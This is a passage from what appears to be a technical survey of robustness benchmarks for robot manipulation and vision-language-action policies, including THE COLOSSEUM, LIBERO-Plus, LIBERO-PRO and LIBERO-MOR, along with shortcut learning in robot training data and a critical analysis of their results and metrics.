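| VGP, altered | Images, with each patch's position in the image | 59.1 | 39.5 |

The point-based policy, DP3, lost much less performance than the two ordinary image policies. VGP, the researchers' own policy, lost even less and scored higher throughout, although it processes images with a pre-trained 2D encoder. The last row changes only how VGP represents position, and most of VGP's advantage disappears. Representing where things are relative to the robot therefore matters most here, and this does not require a 3D encoder.

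The policies in the right-hand column had also trained with randomly placed cameras, so that column does not measure how they respond to a new kind of view. VGP's score fell to 51.4 when the camera angles were outside the training range. VGP also needs calibrated cameras and depth measurements, and its performance declined as Nakura and colleagues added noise to the depth.

Leaving out colour is another way to build invariance into a policy. In *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), a version of DP3 that used colourless points was unaffected by visual disturbances that clearly harmed an image-based policy. However, its success depended strongly on the depth camera's quality, and a policy without colour could not pick out a cup specified by its colour.

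3D geometry does not solve the problem of distractors either. *FP3* (2025) describes a 3D policy that kept working after the researchers moved the camera about 30 degrees and recalibrated it, while an image-based policy failed completely. But when there were other objects around the target, the policies in the study sometimes tried to grasp the wrong one.

### Training on the changed scenes

A changed scene may be harder as well as unfamiliar. For example, a smaller object may be more difficult to grasp, and distractors may hide part of the target object. In such cases, a drop in success overstates how much the policy depended on the original scene.

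To check this, Pumacay and colleagues trained another PerAct policy on 100 demonstrations per task with all the changes present, and tested it under the same conditions. They report these averages:

| Training scenes | Test scenes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 34.5% |
| Original | Everything changed | 6.4% |
| Everything changed | Everything changed | 27.5% |

The generalisation gap is 28.1 percentage points. Training on changed scenes recovered 21.1 of them, or three quarters. The other 7 points remained even though the policy had seen such scenes in training, which suggests that part of the loss comes from a harder task. (The paper's results for individual tasks average 7.2% for PerAct in the second row, and 6.4% for RVT, so the text may quote the wrong policy's figure. The difference is too small to affect the argument.)

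More demonstrations might have closed some of the remaining 7-point gap, though, so it doesn't measure difficulty alone. The policy trained on the same number of demonstrations spread over much more varied scenes, so it saw fewer examples of any one kind of scene. The researchers also ran this control for only one policy and only with every change at once, so it can't show whether an individual change, such as new object colours, made the tasks harder or was merely unfamiliar.

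Even so, few of the benchmarks covered so far include such a control, though it would be useful in all of them. Without it, a researcher cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the training data or the test.

### Do the results hold on a real robot?

Pumacay and colleagues rebuilt four of the tasks with 3D-printed objects, recorded five demonstrations of each task, and trained PerAct on them. They trained a second PerAct policy on the same tasks in simulation and tested both under the same kinds of changes. In the original scenes, the two policies' success rates differed by only 6.67 percentage points.

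THE COLOSSEUM measured how well the two sets of results agreed across the changes using $R^2$, the share of the variation in one set that a straight-line relation to the other accounts for. The average $R^2$ was 0.614. It was between 0.74 and 0.94 for seven factors, including distractors and light colour, and was highest for table colour. For object colour, table texture and camera position, it was only between 0.46 and 0.52.

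Object colour nevertheless had a large effect in both settings. On the real robot, changing the handled object's colour lowered success by 82.6%, while changing its size raised it by 4.34%. In the main simulated test, changing the handled object's colour lowered PerAct's success on these four tasks by 57%.

These $R^2$ values don't establish that a change does similar harm in simulation and in reality. Each one compares results across the four tasks under a single change. If sliding a block is easy and inserting a peg is hard both in simulation and in reality, $R^2$ will be high even if the change does much more harm in one than in the other. The real-robot tests also used only two alternative settings for each factor.

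Pumacay and colleagues also compared artificial combinations of changes with realistic scenes, such as a workbench or a dining table, on the block-sliding task. The robot succeeded in 24%, 64% and 36% of attempts with the three artificial combinations and in 12%, 46% and 20% in the matching realistic scenes. The success rates rank in the same order, but they were higher with the artificial combination in every pair. These averages are more useful than the correlations, which Pumacay and colleagues report as strong for two of the three pairs ($R^2$ values of 0.75 and 0.83). Their data show that both correlations are negative, which cannot be seen from $R^2$ alone. Each correlation also comes from matching five trials in one scene with five in another, and the matching is arbitrary.

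### Later scores

Success rates on THE COLOSSEUM have risen since 2024. *BridgeVLA* (2025) beat the best earlier method by 7.3 percentage points and came first in 13 of 14 test conditions. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *BridgeVLA++* that BridgeVLA turns the points in space into three pictures, seen from the top, front and right, and passes them to a vision-language model that marks the target in each. This combines the 3D policies' tolerance of camera movement with pre-training on ordinary images. *ActiveVLA* (2026), which also chooses which views to examine more closely, reached an average success rate of 65.9%.

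Scenes with every change at once are still difficult. In *Hyperbolic Multiview Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a new pre-training method for a 3D encoder raised average success from 35.6% to 47.5%, but success with every change at once was still only 11.2%, up from 5.3%.

The original challenge ranks policies by the percentage change in their success, and a survey, *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025), also describes the average decrease as the benchmark's measure. But many later papers report average success under the changes, which doesn't measure robustness alone because it also rises when a policy gets better at the original tasks. These papers also usually test 12 single changes instead of 14, presumably leaving out friction and mass.

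### Colosseum V2

Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, rebuilt the benchmark for vision-language-action models. It has 28 tasks, 16 for one arm and 12 for two, and 19 test conditions:

- **Visual (11):** the colour and texture of both objects, the table and the background, as well as light colour, distractors and camera position.
- **Language (4):** a paraphrase of the instruction, an instruction for another task, random English words, or no instruction.
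- **Action (3):** the size of either object, or random starting poses.
- **Combined (1):** all the changes at once.

The benchmark no longer varies friction or mass. Its new simulator, ManiSkill, runs many scenes in parallel on a graphics processor, so researchers can run 200 attempts per condition instead of 25 and finish in under half a day. For a policy that succeeds half the time, the extra attempts reduce the standard error of the measured success rate from 10 percentage points to 3.5.

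Morgan and colleagues compared $\pi_{0.5}$, the pre-trained model that did well in RoboLab, with ACT, a much smaller policy trained from scratch. Both learned from 100 unchanged demonstrations per task. The losses below are averaged over tasks where the policy succeeded at least 10% of the time in the original scene.

| Measure | ACT, one arm | ACT, two arms | $\pi_{0.5}$, one arm | $\pi_{0.5}$, two arms |
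|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the original scenes | 29.2% | 44.5% | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| Loss under visual changes | 28.6% | 29.1% | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Loss with a paraphrased instruction | 0.3% | 0.6% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Loss with random starting poses | 21.8% | 40.9% | 12.9% | 51.4% |

$\pi_{0.5}$ was worse at the original tasks, but its performance dropped much less under visual changes. Morgan and colleagues suggest that its pre-training and larger image encoder explain the smaller drop. They did not test either factor separately, and the two models were also fine-tuned differently.

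The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper does not clearly distinguish relative losses from losses in percentage points. For $\pi_{0.5}$ with two arms, it gives the loss from paraphrasing as 24.0% in one place and 63.6% in another. Both figures would be correct if the success rate fell by 24 points from about 38%. If the visual losses are also in points, the model's loss of 9.9 points is about a quarter of its original success rate, and $\pi_{0.5}$ may look more robust than ACT partly because its original success rate was lower.

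Changes to the instruction made almost no difference to ACT, probably because it ignores the instruction (a later section covers this problem in vision-language-action models). Each task has its own objects, so a policy can tell from the images what to do. For $\pi_{0.5}$ with two arms, the relative loss was 63.6% with a paraphrase, 72.2% with no instruction, 87.8% with an instruction for another task and 91.2% with random words. A model should respond to an instruction for another task, so failing the original task is not necessarily a mistake in that case. The paraphrase is the fairest test of robustness because it keeps the original meaning.

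Morgan and colleagues also ran ACT on a real robot, with five one-arm tasks and seven conditions. Simulated and real success rates had an $R^2$ of 0.49 across the 35 combinations of task and condition. When they divided each rate by the rate in the original scene, simulation and reality differed by 12.3 percentage points on average. The simulator is therefore a rough guide to which changes lower success rates, at least for ACT.

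The ranking of factors also changed. In the first version, distractors, object colour and lighting did the most harm. In the second, Morgan and colleagues single out random starting poses as a main difficulty for both models, and rewording the instruction was a serious problem for $\pi_{0.5}$. The 2024 version didn't test either factor separately, and its demonstrations already varied object positions. Because both the tests and the models changed, the new ranking doesn't show that distractors or colour have stopped mattering.

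Changing object size was one of the milder changes in both versions. In the second, it often helped, because a larger banana, for example, is easier to scoop up. Such gains can distort averages. With two arms, $\pi_{0.5}$ lost only 4.1% on average over the three action changes, even though random starting poses alone lowered its performance by 51.4%.

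## LIBERO-Plus and its successors: stress tests for vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action (VLA) models, such as the $\pi_{0.5}$ that Morgan and colleagues tested in Colosseum V2, map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Most published scores for these models come from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that Liu and colleagues released in 2023 to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks. Researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks each:

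| Suite | What differs between its tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the bowl starts | Put the black bowl next to the cookie box on the plate |
| Object | Which item to move | Put the ketchup in the basket |
| Goal | What to do with the same objects | Turn on the stove |
| Long | Objects, layouts and several steps | Put both moka pots on the stove |

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, list about 20 models with published LIBERO scores, several of which average 96% or more. They argue that these scores may reflect memory, because the test tasks are the same as the training tasks. The instructions, objects, surroundings and goals are identical, and only the starting positions differ, by amounts that are almost invisible. They write this as

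$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(p_0, p_0') \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \ll 1,$$

where $p_0$ and $p_0'$ are the distributions of starting states in training and testing. The total variation distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, as in the measure of diversity shift. A policy could therefore score well by learning 40 movements and recognising which one belongs to the scene in front of it.

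### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, kept LIBERO's tasks but changed the conditions in seven ways:

| Kind of change | Components |
|---|---|
| Layout | Extra objects from a set of 416; a new position or angle for the target object |
| Camera | Distance (up to twice the original), position around the scene, direction |
| Robot | Starting joint angles |
| Language | Irrelevant remarks, descriptions instead of names, instructions that need more reasoning |
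| Light | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows |
| Background | Texture of the room, texture of the work surface |
| Noise | Motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, fog, glass blur |

The paper counts 21 components, although its appendix lists 20. The target's position and the arm's starting pose are relevant factors, but the other visual changes are irrelevant unless an extra object gets in the way.

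Fei and colleagues generated 500 altered tasks for each kind of change in each suite, 14,000 in total. They then removed the tasks that all or most of their baseline models had solved, and balanced the remainder to get 10,030. Removing easy tasks could make models look worse than they would on changes chosen at random. The effect was small for OpenVLA-OFT, which averaged 72.9% over the seven kinds of change in the initial analysis and 71.4% on the final benchmark.

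The table shows success rates from the initial analysis for seven of the ten models. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 970,000 robot recordings, and OpenVLA-OFT is a version fine-tuned with an improved method.

| Model | Original | Camera | Robot | Language | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 4.4% | 25.3% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
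| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites together | 97.6% | 57.9% | 30.6% | 83.6% | 91.6% | 83.6% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 80.0% | 25.3% | 34.3% |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
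| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 67.7% | 75.8% | 70.3% |

Averaged over all ten models, a new camera view lowered success by 62 percentage points and a new starting pose by 60. Noise lowered it by 40 points, changes to layout and lighting by 30 each, changes to language by 25, and changes to the background by 23. Five of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA, so one model family makes up half of each average.

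A wrist camera explains some of the differences. LIBERO-Plus moves only the external camera, so a model that also uses a wrist camera keeps one familiar view. Among the versions of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites, the one with a wrist camera succeeded in 57.9% of tasks under new external views, and the one without it in 16.8%. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external view, three models still succeeded 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of the time. With both views black, success fell almost to zero. A model can therefore do well under new lighting because its wrist view changes little, even if it hasn't learned to ignore light.

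But a second camera doesn't always make a model robust to a new viewpoint. $\pi_0$ also takes several images, and it succeeded in only 15.8% of tasks with a new external view. $\pi_0$-FAST, a variant that encodes actions differently, succeeded in 66.4%. Fei and colleagues credit varied training data for the robustness of both models, but that doesn't explain why their success rates differ so much.

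### Whether the models use the instruction

The fairly small drop in success when instructions are reworded could mean that the models understand language well or that they barely use it. To find out which, Fei and colleagues first gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate on the Object suite hardly changed, and they report a significant drop only on the Long suite.

A blank instruction is a weak test if the scene already reveals the task, because a model that normally uses instructions could infer the task from the image instead. The result is also puzzling for the Goal suite, whose ten tasks share the same objects and layout, so a model without an instruction should rarely choose the right one.

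In the second, stronger test, Fei and colleagues left the scene as it was but changed the instruction and the goal to a different object in view, such as from alphabet soup to tomato sauce. Success dropped nearly to zero. In the recorded examples, the robot usually carried out the original task, for example picking up the alphabet soup when told to pick up the butter.

This is a correlation shift, because the objects and instructions are familiar but their pairing is new. In training, each scene in the Object suite came with one target, so the demonstrations gave the model no reason to use the instruction there. (The next section covers attempts to remove such shortcuts.)

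### What the policies do when an object moves

LIBERO-PRO makes larger changes to object positions than LIBERO's own test does. It also changes the objects' appearance, rewords the instruction, sets a different task or moves the task to another LIBERO environment. The new tasks use only objects and actions from the training set. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 episodes per task, and the table averages their results over all 40 tasks.

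| What changed | OpenVLA | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Object appearance | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| Wording | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| Environment | 68% | 41% | 52% |
| Object positions | 0% | below 1% | 21% |
| Task | 0% | 0% | 1% |

(The OpenVLA figure for the original scenes is far above the 76.5% in LIBERO-Plus and close to OpenVLA-OFT's 97.1%, so Zhou and colleagues may have tested the improved version.)

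The pattern resembles that of the robot in the red-square example that repeats its motion without looking. High scores on new appearances and wordings are therefore not evidence that the models recognise a repainted bottle or understand a paraphrase.

When Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a similar-looking one, the robot picked up the replacement and put it in the basket. When they used a can of alphabet soup instead, the robot made the same movement and tried to pick up the soup. It also moved in nearly the same way when the target was missing or when the instruction was "xxx". A model that could put the bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks failed when one instruction combined them.

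These examples suggest that the robots were largely replaying learned movements. They still used the images to some extent, since the black-image test in LIBERO-Plus reduced success almost to zero. The models probably used the image to recognise a familiar scene and make small corrections to a learned path.

The score of zero in LIBERO-PRO depends partly on how far its designers moved the objects. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ failed completely once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units in the simulator, while $\pi_{0.5}$ had some success up to 0.4. In LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 77.1% of tasks with a new layout, but that figure covers both displaced targets and added objects. Fei and colleagues report that added objects did little harm to five of the ten models and that displaced targets did much more harm.

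Averages also hide how much $\pi_{0.5}$'s performance varied between tasks. On the Goal suite with moved objects, its average success rate was 38%, but it succeeded 88% to 98% of the time on four tasks and never on the other six. On the Object suite, it always succeeded with the barbecue sauce and never with the milk. It may have succeeded where the changes left its usual path nearly correct.

Changing the environment had similarly uneven effects. OpenVLA still succeeded in 97% of attempts on the Goal suite but failed every attempt on the Object suite. LIBERO-Plus changes only the textures of the surroundings, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 92.4% of the time under those changes. Moving a task to a different environment may also change the geometry, and if it does, failure wouldn't show that the model depended on irrelevant features.

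Later papers do not always follow the original protocol. For example, *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) reports LIBERO-PRO results from 20 attempts per task and leaves out the environment change.

### Training on varied scenes

To test whether more varied demonstrations would help, Fei and colleagues replayed LIBERO's recorded actions in altered scenes and kept the successful replays. This gave them over 20,000 demonstrations, which they used to further train the all-suite version of OpenVLA-OFT. The scores below are from the final benchmark.

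| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Robot | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Language | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| All tasks | 67.9% | 79.5% |

Replaying old actions works only when the correct actions have not changed. It can produce unlimited demonstrations with new wallpaper or camera angles, but not with a target in a very different place. Fei and colleagues left displaced targets out of the training set because they could not generate reliable demonstrations of them. The set also contained no new starting poses, and the robot category, which tests those poses, was still by far the weakest after training.

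The improvement on camera views also partly reflects the similarity between the training and test views, which differed by only 5 degrees. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the further-trained model on views that another research group defined. It succeeded in 88.1% of attempts after small camera movements, 65.5% after medium ones and 42.1% after large ones. The average of 65.2% was well below the 92.8% in LIBERO-Plus, but above the 50.3% that OpenVLA-OFT achieved without the extra training.

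Scores on LIBERO-Plus have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) describes a world action model, which predicts both how the scene will develop and what to do. After fine-tuning on the official demonstrations, the model reached 87.8% overall, 2.1 percentage points above $\pi_{0.5}$. It succeeded in 96.2% of tasks with new starting poses, whereas the best model in the original study managed about 50%. The weakness on starting poses was therefore specific to the 2025 models, not a limit of imitation learning. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remained unsolved.

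Small differences between published totals mean little, because researchers don't all run the full benchmark. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used a 15% sample, with one attempt at each of 1,506 tasks. For a model that succeeds 85% of the time, this gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points.

### Repairing a model with one demonstration

Li and colleagues argue that VLA models are more capable than they appear in the stress tests. In their view, a new camera angle distorts the visual encoder's features, but the rest of the model still has the skills to do the task. If so, a small correction to those features should restore performance.

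Their simplest correction, Feature Token Modulation, rescales and shifts the encoder's output $F$:

$$\hat{F} = (1 + \gamma) \odot F + \beta.$$

The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have 2,048 entries each and are the same for every image, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Everything else in the model stays frozen. A second method, Feature Linear Adaptation, adds a product of two narrow matrices to the weights of each encoder layer, $W' = W + BA$. For comparison, Li and colleagues applied LoRA, a standard method of the same kind, across the whole model. They trained each method on a single human demonstration per task in the new visual conditions. The table shows how often $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded from new viewpoints.

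| Adaptation | Trained parameters | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.5% |
| Feature Token Modulation | about 4,000 | 87.1% |
| Feature Linear Adaptation | 4.7 million | 90.8% |
| LoRA across the model | 467 million | 90.3% |

This is good evidence for their diagnosis. Two fixed vectors can hardly teach a robot how to open a drawer, so the model must already have had most of the skill. The adaptation reached a similar success rate (90.7%) with clumsy demonstrations, which also suggests that the policy wasn't learning its movements from them.

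The paper's theoretical argument is less convincing. Its theorem shows that the corrected policy will act much like the original one if the corrected features lie close to $z_s^{\star}$, the average of the training features. But $z_s^{\star}$ is the same for every input, so features that always stayed close to it would no longer contain useful information about where objects are. The theorem therefore does not explain why the correction works.

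The results also don't contradict LIBERO-PRO, because they concern different changes. Li and colleagues' benchmark, Libero-V, varies camera views, lighting, textures and noise. It leaves out new object positions, starting poses and instructions, which require different actions. $\pi_{0.5}$ already scored 96.2% with new lighting, 96.0% with new textures and 93.5% with noise, so nearly all the improvement on Libero-V came from the new camera views. A model that had memorised where the ketchup stands could still recover fully once the correction made the scene recognisable again.

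The adapted model also gets information that the other models did not have. Someone who bumps a camera would have to notice the problem, record a demonstration of each task and retrain the model. That may be a practical repair, but it does not show that the model is robust to an unexpected change. A stricter test of the diagnosis would adapt the model with demonstrations of half the tasks and test it on the other half. If the camera change distorts the features in the same way across all tasks, the correction should also work on the tasks left out of the adaptation.

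Li and colleagues also adapted $\pi_{0.5}$ to a new viewpoint on a real robot. They report consistent success on five tasks but give no success rates. In one example, the robot adjusted its path when someone moved the block by hand. This is some evidence against pure replay, but one example doesn't show how often the robot adjusts.

### Faults that the camera does not show

A robot may also receive a wrong reading of its own joints or carry out a command late. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests 22 disturbances, each at three strengths, across vision, language, proprioception (the robot's readings of its own position), action and environment. With 40 tasks and five random seeds, this gives 13,200 disturbed episodes per model, compared with 200 undisturbed ones.

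| Model | Undisturbed | Disturbed | Retained success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 97.0% | 62.7% | 64.6% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62.3% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50.2% |

The overall score gives equal weight to each disturbance, so vision, with ten of the 22, counts five times as much as the environment, with two. Results for single disturbances are more useful:

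| Disturbance | Mean retained success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the view blocked | 32.7% | 22.8–44.2% |
| Errors in the gripper's reported pose | 39.1% | 29.3–50.7% |
| Motion blur | 45.9% | 2.3–68.6% |
| Delayed actions | 47.7% | 42.3–58.8% |
| Distracting text in the instruction | 48.5% | 0.4–71.7% |
| Distractor object | 78.0% | – |

Blocking part of the view hurt every model badly. This can hide the target, so performance may have dropped partly because the task was harder, not because the models relied on irrelevant features. Adding a distractor object did the least harm. In THE COLOSSEUM, distractors were among the most damaging changes for the smaller 3D policies. Pre-training may not explain the difference, since the two benchmarks also use different tasks and objects.

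Errors in the gripper's reported pose caused the second-largest loss, although they leave the images and instruction unchanged. A purely visual benchmark would miss this weakness, and training on recoloured or blurred images does not expose a policy to wrong position readings. Models also differed in how much they relied on the pose reading. When Chen and colleagues removed it at the strongest setting, OpenVLA-OFT, AVA-VLA and TBD-VLA kept 7.0%, 5.3% and 0.5% of their success, while the other four models stayed roughly stable.

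The averages for motion blur and distracting text hide equally large differences. OpenVLA-OFT kept 64–67% of its success under the other language changes, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained distracting text. It failed almost completely even at the mildest level, so it did respond to the words in the instruction, even though it did not need them on the Object suite. Under motion blur, the same model's retained success fell gradually, from 60.5% at the mildest level to 28.6% and then 2.2%, while TBD-VLA's stayed near 68% at all three levels.

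Oddly, the loss of about a third didn't grow as the blur got stronger, and other mild disturbances also had surprisingly large effects. With changed brightness, $\pi_{0.5}$ kept 76.8% of its success, a success rate of about 74%, whereas it scored 96.2% under new lighting in Libero-V. The brightness changes in LIBERO-MOR may have been harsher. But LIBERO-MOR also stops every episode after 220 steps, so an episode could count as a failure when the disturbance only slows the robot, especially on the Long suite. Running the same episodes with the disturbance strength set to zero would show how much of the loss comes from the test procedure.

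### Several changes at once

Xie and colleagues had found in Factor World that two changes together were usually about as hard as the worse one alone. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes with a different measure. Let $s_{00}$ be a model's success rate without changes, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ its rates with one change, and $s_{11}$ its rate with both. Their measure is the covariance between the two changes among successful trials. Substituting the success rates into their definition simplifies it to

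$$\Delta = \frac{s_{00}\,s_{11} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{(s_{00} + s_{10} + s_{01} + s_{11})^2}.$$

This is zero when the two changes act independently, so that the shares of success retained under each one multiply.

For example, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of tasks in the original scenes, 59.7% with new camera views and 77.1% with new layouts. If the effects of the two changes were independent, it would succeed in about 47% of tasks with both. If it hypothetically succeeded in only 40%, $\Delta$ would be about $-0.01$, so even a noticeable interaction produces a small $\Delta$.

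Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials per condition with OpenVLA-OFT and reported consistently negative values, which means that pairs of changes did more harm than they would if their effects were independent. This test is stricter than the one in Factor World, and the two findings come from different models and scenes, so they don't necessarily conflict.

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) goes further by combining changes from up to three categories: what the cameras see, how the scene is arranged, and how the robot carries out its commands. It covers 11 factors with 268 possible values. A change can be static, such as a camera moved before the episode begins, or dynamic, such as a camera that keeps moving while the robot works. Dynamic changes are in principle harder to compensate for, because a correction made at the start does not stay valid.

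Because testing every combination would take too long, Xiao and colleagues first measured the effect of single factors and used the results to choose three combinations. They tested 12 VLA models on 270 new scenarios. The mean R-Score, their measure of robustness, fell from 16.5 when the combination used factors from one category to 2.9 when it used factors from three. No model led on all three combinations. Each combination contains different factors, so the decline may partly reflect the choice of factors as well as the number of categories.

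The scenarios were difficult even without these changes. The models completed 32.9% of new tasks that resembled LIBERO's and 7.2% of those that went beyond it. SimpleVLA-RL, with a reported 99.1% on LIBERO, averaged 8.0%. These low scores support Zhou and colleagues' argument about memorisation, since a model that had learned the skills behind LIBERO's tasks should manage similar new ones. They also make the R-Scores hard to compare with LIBERO-MOR's results, which are based on tasks the models had almost mastered.

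Training on combined changes helped more than training on single ones. Xiao and colleagues took scenarios that every model had failed, recorded successful demonstrations in some of them and fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on these demonstrations. Its score rose by 31.8 points on separate scenarios with one chosen combination of changes. Fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus's single-factor data raised the score by only 10.9 points, despite using more demonstrations. The comparison favours Xiao and colleagues' data because they collected it to address the weaknesses that the test measures. Still, the result shows that training on separate changes may not prepare a model for combined ones.

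## Shortcuts in the training data, and attempts to remove them

Xing and colleagues told three general-purpose robot policies to put a spoon on a towel in SimplerEnv, but all three consistently reached for a coke can instead. The policies had trained on Open X-Embodiment (OXE), a pool of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. One part of the pool, called Bridge, contains the spoon task, but only another part, the recordings made for RT-1, shows a robot picking up a coke can. The policies had seen the instruction in training, but the scene presumably resembled the RT-1 recordings, and they repeated the action from those recordings.

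OpenVLA-OFT made the same kind of mistake in LIBERO-Plus when it picked up the alphabet soup after being told to pick up the butter. The four LIBERO suites in that test have only 40 tasks between them, but the OXE result shows that a much larger training set does not by itself prevent such mistakes.

### A large collection in separate pieces

Xing and colleagues examined 27 of the datasets that make up OXE. Together they contain 182,158 different tasks, but only 165 occur in more than one dataset, and most datasets have fewer than ten tasks. The images hardly overlap either. When they plotted the first frame of each recording by its visual features, the datasets formed separate clusters, whereas ordinary image collections were mixed together.

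They measured the variety within a dataset as

$$S = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\,\|z - z'\|^2}\right]},$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the representations of two randomly chosen first frames, scaled to length 1, and $t$ is 20. By this measure, even DROID, which its creators designed to be varied, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than the image collections. The exponential makes this gap look larger than it is. If every pair of frames had a squared distance of 0.5, $S$ would be about 22,000, and at a squared distance of 1 it would be about 485 million. The ranking is more informative than the size of the gap.

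### How much the camera view gives away

If each laboratory records its own tasks with its own camera, the view reveals which tasks are possible. Xing and colleagues measure this link between a relevant factor $u$, such as the target object, and an irrelevant factor $v$, such as the viewpoint, with the normalised mutual information

$$\bar{I}(u, v) = \frac{2\,I(u, v)}{H(u) + H(v)}.$$

The entropy $H$ is the number of bits needed to specify a factor's value, which is $\log_2 k$ for $k$ equally likely values. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that one factor provides about the other. $\bar{I}$ is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

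Suppose the training set consists of two equally large sub-datasets that share no objects and no viewpoints. Within each one, object and viewpoint are independent. The measure then follows in three steps:

1. The viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset a recording comes from, which is 1 bit, and nothing more about the object. So $I(u, v) = 1$.
2. Specifying the object takes 1 bit for the sub-dataset plus the average entropy within the two, so $H(u) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}[H(u_1) + H(u_2)]$. The same holds for $v$.
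3. Let $C = H(u_1) + H(u_2) + H(v_1) + H(v_2)$ be the total entropy within the sub-datasets. Then $H(u) + H(v) = 2 + C/2$, and

$$\bar{I}(u, v) = \frac{2}{2 + C/2} = \frac{4}{C + 4}.$$

The last column below shows how often a policy would choose the right object if it used only the viewpoint.

| Equally likely values of each factor, per sub-dataset | $C$ | $I$ | $\bar{I}$ | Right object from the viewpoint alone |
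|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 1 | always |
| 2 | 4 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 8 | 12 | 1 bit | 0.25 | 1 in 8 |

More variety lowers $\bar{I}$, but the viewpoint still provides 1 bit of information in every row. The shortcut remains available, though it is less useful because the policy must also identify which of the eight objects to pick up.

The measure can also fall even when the shortcut is as useful as before. If each sub-dataset has eight viewpoints but only one object, $C$ is 6 and $\bar{I}$ is 0.4, although the viewpoint still determines the object completely. Variety in the relevant factor is therefore what makes the shortcut fail in training.

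When the sub-datasets share some values, Xing and colleagues give an upper bound instead:

$$\bar{I}(u, v) \le \frac{4 - C_{\text{int}}}{C + 4 - C_{\text{int}}}.$$

$C_{\text{int}}$ is the sum of four shares: for each of the two sub-datasets, the share of recordings whose object also occurs in the other, and the share whose viewpoint does. It ranges from 0, where the bound reduces to the earlier formula, to 4, where the bound is 0.

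For example, suppose one camera records only a tissue bag and another only a snack bag, so $\bar{I}$ is 1. If both cameras also record a third object, and it appears in half of each sub-dataset, $C$ becomes 2 and $C_{\text{int}}$ becomes 1. The bound on $\bar{I}$ is then 0.6, and the exact value is 0.4.

Both results assume that the factors are independent within each sub-dataset. Xing and colleagues call this assumption approximately valid, but their own examples show that it can fail. In an OXE dataset from a Berkeley laboratory, the background changed as people moved around, and the task changed at the same times. In another, CMU Stretch, different scenes had different tasks.

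The proof of the bound also requires shared values to be equally common in both sub-datasets. Suppose both contain the same two objects and the same two viewpoints, but the first object and the first viewpoint each occur in 90% of recordings in one sub-dataset and 10% in the other. The bound is 0, but $\bar{I}$ is 0.32. Owning the same objects is therefore not enough if two laboratories mostly use different ones.

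These formulas describe the data, so they cannot show whether a network will use the shortcut. Xing and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why policies follow the image rather than the instruction. In a linear policy whose weights start at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to the covariance between its input and the action. If the sub-datasets differ more in one input, that input's weight grows faster. OXE's datasets differ more in their images than in their instructions, so the policy would learn to use the images first. The argument covers only the first training step of a very simple model.

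### Swapping the viewpoints

Xing and colleagues tested the theory on LIBERO's Spatial suite, whose ten tasks differ in where the bowl starts. They trained policies on two groups of tasks, each filmed from its own range of camera angles, and then created a correlation shift by swapping the angles between the groups.

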